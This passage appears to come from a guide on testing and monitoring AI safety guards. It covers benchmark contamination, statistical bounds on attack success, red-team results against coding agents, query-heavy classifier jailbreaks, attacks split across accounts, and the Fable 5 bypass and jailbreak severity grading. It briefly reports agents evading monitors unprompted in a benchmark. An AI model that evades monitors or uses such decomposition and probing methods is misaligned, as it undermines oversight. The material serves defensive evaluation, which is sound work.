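A company that picked its guard by the public scores would have chosen the model whose score fell the most on the new prompts. The two columns aren't quite comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only ten of the new ones were. But this difference can't explain the drop in Qwen3Guard's score, because its overall results imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the harmful new ones.

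A company should compare guards by how many new attacks they catch at a rate of false alarms it can accept. Young argues for judging them mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, but that is a poor criterion on its own because a guard can lose little by being weak from the start. The older IBM model caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and failed to clear a third of the harmless ones. A program that blocked everything would have scored higher on the public prompts, at 62%. The IBM model's loss of 6.5 points is also smaller than the margin of error for the new prompts, which Young puts at 8.2 points.

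### When the guard has seen the test

One possible cause of such drops is contamination, where a model's training data includes the material later used to test it. Developers who need examples of attacks will naturally use public collections, which are easy to download. A guard trained on these may catch a prompt it has seen before but miss a new one with the same purpose.

Young considers contamination likely enough to worry about but can't prove it, because other causes would produce the same figures. A guard may have learned the style of published attacks without having seen the ones in the test. The new prompts were also harder. Harmful requests in the public collections tend to state their aim openly, while many of Young's included a plausible professional reason, and he wrote them in styles he expected to work.

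To tell whether a guard misses a new attack because it is unfamiliar or because it is harder, a tester can change the form of a known attack while keeping its difficulty as close as possible to the original. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) reports a similar test of 15 guard models on 100 very dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, first unaltered and then altered in various ways. Simple changes made most of the models miss many more of the dangerous requests.

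Four IBM models seemed to withstand many of the alterations, but under one kind, all four flagged at least 92% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% to 3% of the same requests unaltered. The models had apparently learned to treat the alteration itself as a sign of danger, so a test that used only harmful requests would have counted this behavior as a success.

The same four models had missed at most 2% of the dangerous requests under one published attack. Bassani and Sanchez reworded the attack but kept its logic, and the models then missed between 29% and 98%, counting the most effective variant for each request. This suggests that the models had been trained on the original attack or something like it. However, the reworded attack also worked better against the other models, so part of the rise may be because it is stronger.

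Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating good results in their study as evidence that a guard is robust in general. A guard that misses blatantly dangerous requests has a weakness, but a guard that catches 100 of them may still miss subtler ones.

### No successes in 720 attempts

In the summer of 2026, the firm Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code's auto mode for Anthropic by planting hostile instructions in material that coding agents would read. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

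A success rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a perfect score would have been less than 5%.

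However, ten attempts at the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. If an attack fails the first time because the model detects the trick, it will probably fail the other nine times for the same reason. In the extreme case, the attack in each scenario either always works or never does, so the repeats add no information. The test then contains only 72 observations, and the bound is about 4%.

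The truth probably lies somewhere between these two cases. If *c* is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, the 720 attempts are worth

720 / (1 + 9c)

independent ones. This is the same arithmetic that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two.

| Correlation within a scenario | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
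| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

We can't estimate *c* from a test with no successes, so a cautious reader should use 4%. The testers would have needed more scenarios, rather than more repeats of the same ones, to lower that figure.

Both bounds also assume that future attacks come from the same pool as the 72 scenarios, but an attacker has no reason to stay in that pool. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that was not among the 72 scenarios. By Crosley's account, Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and is not a security guarantee, and that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access. Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with how Anthropic had publicised the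 zero. Crosley considers the reply honest but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the figure as a property of the product.

#### How much of the zero is due to the guard

The same attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one success in 720 attempts, with about a 52% chance of seeing none. The test supports a claim about the models and auto mode together, but it provides hardly any evidence about what auto mode adds, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to stop.

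The attacks did succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent. They worked in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and in 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This half of the study is more informative for measuring a guard, although OpenAI changed the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

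None of these systems faced an adaptive attacker. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, then used them unchanged on the newer ones. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He also pointed out that auto mode had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers.

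The 11% and the zero are consistent because the two tests measured different things. In the study with paid testers, the classifier was given a dangerous command and had to block it. In the test by Trajectory Labs, an attack first had to get the model to propose something dangerous, which rarely happened. A company that connects the same guard to an agent that is easier to trick should expect results closer to those of the first study.

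### Attacks made for the test

A monitor that watches for harm by the agent itself is harder to test, because there are no real cases to collect before deployment. Developers therefore have a model produce transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, and count how many the monitor catches. AISI found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of such transcripts, depending on how they were generated.

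A larger sample would not have revealed the problem, because ten thousand transcripts produced by the easiest method give a very precise estimate of how the monitor handles only that method. Mixing the methods doesn't help much either. If nine tenths of the attacks came from the easiest method and one tenth from the hardest, the monitor would miss about 2.5% overall, which is not the miss rate for either method. A company should use several methods and report the result for each, starting with the worst. Even the worst result may be too optimistic, because invented attacks may not represent what agents would really do. AISI regards showing that they do as an unsolved problem.

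### A test plan for the mail assistant

A company can test its guards much better than by replaying a stored collection of attacks, and it doesn't need a research laboratory to do so. It should first write down which attackers the guards are meant to stop.

#### What the attacker knows and can spend

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker. The first knows everything about a model, including its internal values, the second sees only its scores, and the third sees only its final output. They advise developers to give human testers the details of every defence. The company might describe four test attackers for the mail assistant as follows.

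| Attacker in the test | Knows | May spend |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest employee | What the assistant tells him | 50 requests under his own name |
| Stranger | The commercial product, of which he owns a copy | 10,000 tries on the copy, then five emails |
| Informed expert | The full design and every guard's score | Two weeks |
| The agent itself | Its tools, and the reasons given for blocks | As many steps as a normal task allows |

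The last row matters even without an attacker. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks, published in September 2026, that each require something a monitor forbids. Nobody told the agents to evade the monitor, but with three tries at a task, their evasion rate reached 88%.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts. The tests differ in other ways too, but by the rule above, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, so the two results are closer than they look.

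A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can try many times. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported on a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, an average of about 900 each. About 62,000 attacks succeeded, or 3.4%, and every agent failed at least once. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent tries has a 50% chance of at least one success.

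#### Fresh cases

The company should have people write new attacks for the test and withhold some from whoever maintains the guards. Apollo Research did this for auto mode. It first shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then retested the classifier on a second set that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

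The second set makes the improvement credible, because Anthropic could have improved results on the first set just by fixing individual examples. The newly missed 2% is a reason to keep old attacks in the tests as well, since a change that helps with new cases can undo earlier protection. However, once the maintainers have adjusted a guard in response to a case, that case can no longer serve as a fresh test.

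To show with 95% confidence that a guard's miss rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 independent test cases without a miss. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Rewordings of the same planted instruction aren't independent, so ten of them don't count as ten cases.

#### The whole system and ordinary mail

Testers should attack the complete assistant with its guards on, then repeat the attacks with the guards off, as in the tests for failure correlation. If they record every guard's verdict, they can see where a successful attack got through.

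The harmless requests for the same test can come from the employees, who send them all week. The company should use thousands, since 500 requests without a false alarm show only that the false alarm rate is probably below 0.6%. It should also add harmless requests that look like the attacks. If testers disguise a theft in unusual formatting, they should put an innocent request in that formatting too. This would have exposed the IBM models' behavior immediately.

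#### Checking the grader

Testers often use another language model to judge whether each attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues warn that such graders can be fooled like any other classifier, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. An automated attacker that searches for a high score may find inputs that the grader counts as successful attacks but that do no harm.

Errors in either direction can distort a low rate badly. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, 720 failures will produce about seven false successes. If it overlooks a fifth of the real successes, a count of zero supports a weaker bound:

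3 / (720 × 0.8) ≈ 0.5%

Testers of the mail assistant can place a marked file in the mailbox and check the mail server's records to see whether it reached an outside address, which is a better check than a model's opinion. For cases without such evidence, people should read every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and compare their interpretation with the transcript.

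Some guards also produce output that isn't a verdict. In Young's study, two models answered the harmful request they were supposed to judge, one in 11% of its responses and the other in 14%. The company has to decide beforehand how its software treats such output, and the grader has to count it the same way.

#### Who does the testing

People who build a guard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind while building it. Outsiders bring other ideas, and people are still better than programs at finding attacks that work. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a selection of defences, and an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases while human participants succeeded in all of them. The humans had the advantage of numbers, since more than 500 people took part and a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. A company will hire far fewer people, so it should use programs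 as well.

Testers also need time to develop an adaptive attack, so a shorter test favours the defender and should lead to a more modest claim. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get five days.

When testers find no successful attack, the company can use the hours they spent to put a rough upper bound on the success rate. If successes occur at a constant rate and none occurs in *T* hours, the rate is below 3/*T* per hour with 95% confidence. For example, 120 hours without a success suggest that similar testers would need at least 40 hours on average to find one. Assuming a constant rate makes the result look better for the company, because attackers learn as they go and may succeed more often in later hours.

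#### What to publish

A reader can't interpret a success rate without knowing how the testers obtained it. The company, or the developer that sells the guards, should publish:

- what the test attackers knew, how many tries they had and how long they worked
- the number of separate scenarios as well as the number of attempts
- how the testers produced the attacks, with a result for each method
- the success rate with the guards switched off
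- the false alarm rate at the same thresholds, and on what traffic
- how people checked the grader
- the exact versions tested, the date, and who paid

The attacks themselves don't belong on this list while they still work. Young withheld detailed templates and informed the organisations that deploy the models he tested. Bassani and Sanchez reserved the right to hold back their materials until researchers had substantially fixed the problems. Outside testers can still check the results if the company gives them the attacks in confidence.

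### What a company may claim from each result

| Result | Supports the claim that | Does not support the claim that |
|---|---|---|
| Few misses on public attacks | The guards stop many people who reuse known attacks | They will stop a new attack |
| Few misses on fresh attacks | They handle new attacks of the same kinds, within the margin of error | They will stop someone who adapts to them |
| No successes in *n* independent attempts | The success rate on similar attempts is probably below 3/n | The rate is zero |
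| No success by informed, adaptive testers | People with similar skill, knowledge and time would probably struggle | Nobody can get through |
| Fewer successes with the guards than without | The guards helped this model against these attacks | They would help another model as much |
| One confirmed success | The system can fail in this way | It will often do so |

No row in the table supports a claim that the guards are secure. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a test that doesn't break a defence has only failed to prove that it is broken. The claim in the fourth row is the most useful to a company worried about a determined thief, but it has to include the testers' knowledge, time and skill. AISI reports its own results partly in this form. For certain kinds of harmful request, it needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as it did to jailbreak another released six months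 earlier.

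## Watching traffic and repairing guards after a bypass

A guard that judges each request alone treats an attacker's 300,000th attempt like his first. Even if only one attempt in 100,000 gets past it, 300,000 independent attempts give him a 95% chance of at least one success. But almost all of his attempts fail, leaving a pattern of failures that an honest user would hardly ever produce.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and the classifiers flagged many of them. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars, so price alone would not deter an attacker. However, the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says that so many flags would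 probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

Few attackers could carry out this attack today. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Both developers have since added protections against it. But UK AISI doesn't think the attack exploits a single flaw that a patch can remove, and it doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

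### Counting an account's flags

The simplest form of batch-level monitoring counts how often the guards flag each account. Suppose a provider closes an account after *k* flags, and the guards flag a share *s* of an attacker's queries. Each account then lasts for about k/s queries, so an attack that needs *N* queries uses up about

N·s / k

accounts. If the guards flag half of 660,000 queries and the provider allows 20 flags, the attacker needs about 16,500 accounts. A rate limit, which caps how many queries an account may send, also slows him down. At 1,000 queries a day, a single account would take almost two years.

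Honest users also get flagged. If a guard wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, someone who sends 2,000 a month gets one false flag on average and will almost never reach 20. But false flags are concentrated among people with unusual work. A programmer who writes security software might have 2% of her requests flagged, or 40 a month, and a strict rule would close her account within weeks. It is safer to have the count trigger a rate limit and a review by a person, who can see what she was working on before deciding whether to ban her.

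A delayed review can draw on more evidence than an instant ban, but the company still needs a guard that checks each of the mail assistant's transfers before it happens.

The company also misses the failed attempts of a stranger who practises on his own copy of the assistant, and receives only the few emails he sends at the end. If the vendor runs the product on its own servers, it receives those failed attempts and is much better placed to notice him, so the company should ask whether the vendor looks for repeated probing and warns its customers.

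### Earlier research on repeated probing

Image recognition researchers worked on this problem before chatbots were common. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each account's queries and searching them for signs of an attack in progress. The aim was to detect an attacker before he found an input that worked, without having to recognise any single input as malicious.

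*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the design that later detectors share. The detector stores a compact description of every query. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the detector rejects it or bans the account. This works because attackers who improve an input step by step tend to send many near-copies.

The first detector cleared its memory after each detection because comparing queries took a lot of computation. *Blacklight* (2020) reported that this detector therefore caught only a small share of an attack's queries, which a persistent attacker with several accounts could exploit. Blacklight's own detector cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%, but these were existing attacks that had not been adapted to the detector.

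Detection also has to come early. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a detector may act too late if it waits until queries are close to the decision boundary. By then the attacker has almost succeeded and can finish from another account or on a substitute model.

Similarity between requests is harder to interpret in text than in images, because honest users also send many similar texts. An employee may send the same reminder to 200 suppliers, and a programmer may rerun one prompt all afternoon with small edits. Similarity is therefore better evidence of an attack when the guards have also flagged the requests as suspicious.

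### Linking requests from different accounts

Per-account rules assume that an attacker uses only one account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines defences that judge all of a user's past queries together, and notes that attackers may try to evade them by switching accounts. In a case Anthropic described in 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets, splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

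In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for distributed attacks as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and clusters it with similar requests from any account. If a new request has a high score, or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set limit, a language model reviews the cluster's most suspicious requests together.

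Suppose the ordinary monitor blocks requests at a score of 0.9, and five related requests from five accounts each score 0.4, so it would block none of them individually. If the limit for the sum of a cluster's five highest scores is 1.8, these requests exceed it with a total of 2.0 and go to the language model, which can then identify them as parts of one attack.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks on computer systems among ordinary conversations with coding agents and chatbots. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor detected 85% of the attacks and wrongly interrupted 4.3% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone would have had to interrupt 9% of them to detect as many attacks. Their monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of the traffic.

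An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may still have completed much of the task. The false alarm rate is far too high for refusals in a commercial product. A stricter setting interrupted 1.5% of harmless conversations and detected 66% of the attacks, but that false alarm rate is still about 30 times the share of requests that Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers flag. A provider could instead use such a monitor to choose cases for review. The advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and attacks in real traffic are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100.

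Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They found that related requests could end up in different clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack when they changed accounts. Some testers tried to mislead the reviewing model, which caught them in 82% of those sessions. It missed the other 18%, so a model that reviews suspicious traffic needs the same protection from persuasion as any other guard.

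### Attackers the provider can't link or see

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can use accounts that the provider can't link and can retry after a block. It proves that no monitor relying on the requests alone can reliably stop this attacker from completing a task made of innocent-looking parts without also blocking many honest users. The provider then needs other evidence, such as reliable identity checks, or has to make new accounts costly. Both measures put off honest users, and identity checks also reduce their privacy.

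Hundreds of employees in an office may share one internet address, as may all the customers of a service that passes their requests on to a model. Blocking the address punishes all of them for one person's misuse, but if the provider ignores it, it may lose the only link between the attacker's accounts. The provider can look more closely at accounts that share an address without banning anyone on that basis alone.

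Monitoring over weeks also means storing what people wrote. Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order* mentions that Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of concerns about Anthropic's new data retention policy. A company can reduce such concerns by keeping flag counts for months but the full text of requests for only a few days, and by limiting who may read the text. But if it deletes the text early, it can't search old traffic for an attack it learns about later.

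Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the provider can't see what they do and nobody can rate-limit or ban them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports concerns about such models. An attacker can also practise on one and send the guarded system only the attempts that worked. Batch-level monitoring is therefore most effective against attackers who have to use the guarded system itself to search for a bypass.

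### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

After learning of a bypass, a provider has to decide how serious it is and repair the guard. The repair of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers is unusually well documented, partly because the US government became involved.

Anthropic released the model on June 9. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after the finding reached Washington, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, a source said the company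 had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* explains that the administration reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

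Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the Amazon paper showed ordinary defensive work, and that no repair could block this work without making the model worse for defenders. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she thought the technique was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though by her account her colleagues had not read the paper.

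The guard did fail, because Fable at first refused to review the code for security flaws and later gave the researchers what they wanted. The evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new is fairly good, but much of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic approached. These comparisons also don't settle the government's reasonable worry that a technique that works on minor tasks might, with more effort, work on dangerous ones. Only further testing could show whether it does.

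A second dispute was about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past Fable's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. It said that some of his examples didn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to obtain truly dangerous material. Such a review is a sensible response to any report, but if it relies on the classifier that failed, it may miss the same cases again.

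### The retrained classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported the 99% figure, which comes from Anthropic.

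Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier wrongly flagged more requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how many more. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the repair was worthwhile. If, for example, the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.2% of coding requests, it would interrupt 20,000 more in every ten million to block something that weaker models would do anyway.

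Moussouris had predicted this outcome. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that defenders now got a weaker model for everyday work, and that most organisations would never qualify for the less restricted Mythos. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to get in defenders' way. Her criticism is persuasive for this repair because, by Anthropic's own account, it improved safety only slightly. It would be less persuasive if the bypass had given attackers skills they couldn't get elsewhere. The added false alarms were partly temporary, since Fable 5.1 later intervened less often and was allowed to look for vulnerabilities.

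### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

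The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once someone knows it
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

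If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous in itself, no repair is possible soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

Suppose a jailbreak makes a model better than any available tool at one kind of attack work. A tester finds it after months of effort and reports it privately. Somebody later posts it online, and a year after that, free tools can do the same work.

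| Axis | Reported privately | Posted online | Free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero |
| Breadth | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium | Medium | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero | Highest | Not scored |
| Result | Provisional level from the total | Higher total, perhaps a higher level | CJS-0 |

The model behaves the same in all three columns. A company should therefore regrade an open case when the technique leaks or the available tools improve. The score also depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the Amazon bypass would score at or close to zero for capability gain. The draft would thus support Anthropic's position in the dispute, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

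Adding the scores is simple, but it can hide important differences. A small gain that is broad, easy and public may get the same total as a large gain that is narrow, difficult and secret. In the first case, the company should repair the guard quickly because many people can use the bypass, while in the second it should search past traffic to find out whether a skilled attacker has already used it. The company should therefore keep the four scores as well as the level.

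Anthropic presented the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

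### Reports from outsiders

A provider can repair only the bypasses it knows about, and outsiders find many of them. In July, Anthropic opened a program on the HackerOne platform for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

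Reporting often works less well than this. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to make repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. He found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. If a developer ignores a report, the researcher may give up, publish the technique or take it to the authorities.

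Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI published advice on such programs in September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two bodies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a program doesn't by itself make a model safer. The mail assistant's vendor should also ask how many attempts a bypass took, because one that works every time is more urgent than one that worked once in 500.

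The institute set a good example of careful disclosure with its own attack. It told Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing, gave them time to respond, and withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the method. Other defenders still learned what they needed to know: classifiers that judge one interaction at a time could fail, and the attacker's failed attempts would have been visible.

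### Repairing more than the reported case

Suppose a stranger's email gets the mail assistant to send a contract to the wrong address. The company adds the email to the monitor's training data, and the retrained monitor stops 99 of 100 copies of it. Testers then write 100 new emails that make the same attack in different words, and the monitor stops 60. The monitor has mostly learned the wording of one email, which a test using only copies of that email would not have revealed.

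The 99% result for Fable's new classifier likewise covers only one reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other techniques that exploit the same weakness. Auto mode's strengthened classifier, for instance, still missed about half of the unseen attacks that had got past the old version.

An outside test provides some evidence about Fable's safeguards after the repair. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it cost FAR.AI, under identical conditions, to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI couldn't reliably jailbreak Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. The results are encouraging for Fable's safeguards as a whole, but FAR.AI published them four weeks after the relaunch and didn't compare the old classifier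 with the new one, so they don't show how much the repair contributed.

After a bypass, the company should search its logs for earlier uses of the same technique and have people who didn't repair the guard write new variants of it. It should then repeat its earlier tests, including those on harmless mail.

Sometimes the company can avoid relying on the monitor to recognise the attack. If the employee has to confirm every transfer to an address that isn't in the company's records, the wording of the stranger's email matters much less. But an attacker who has taken over the lawyer's real mailbox would still get the contract.
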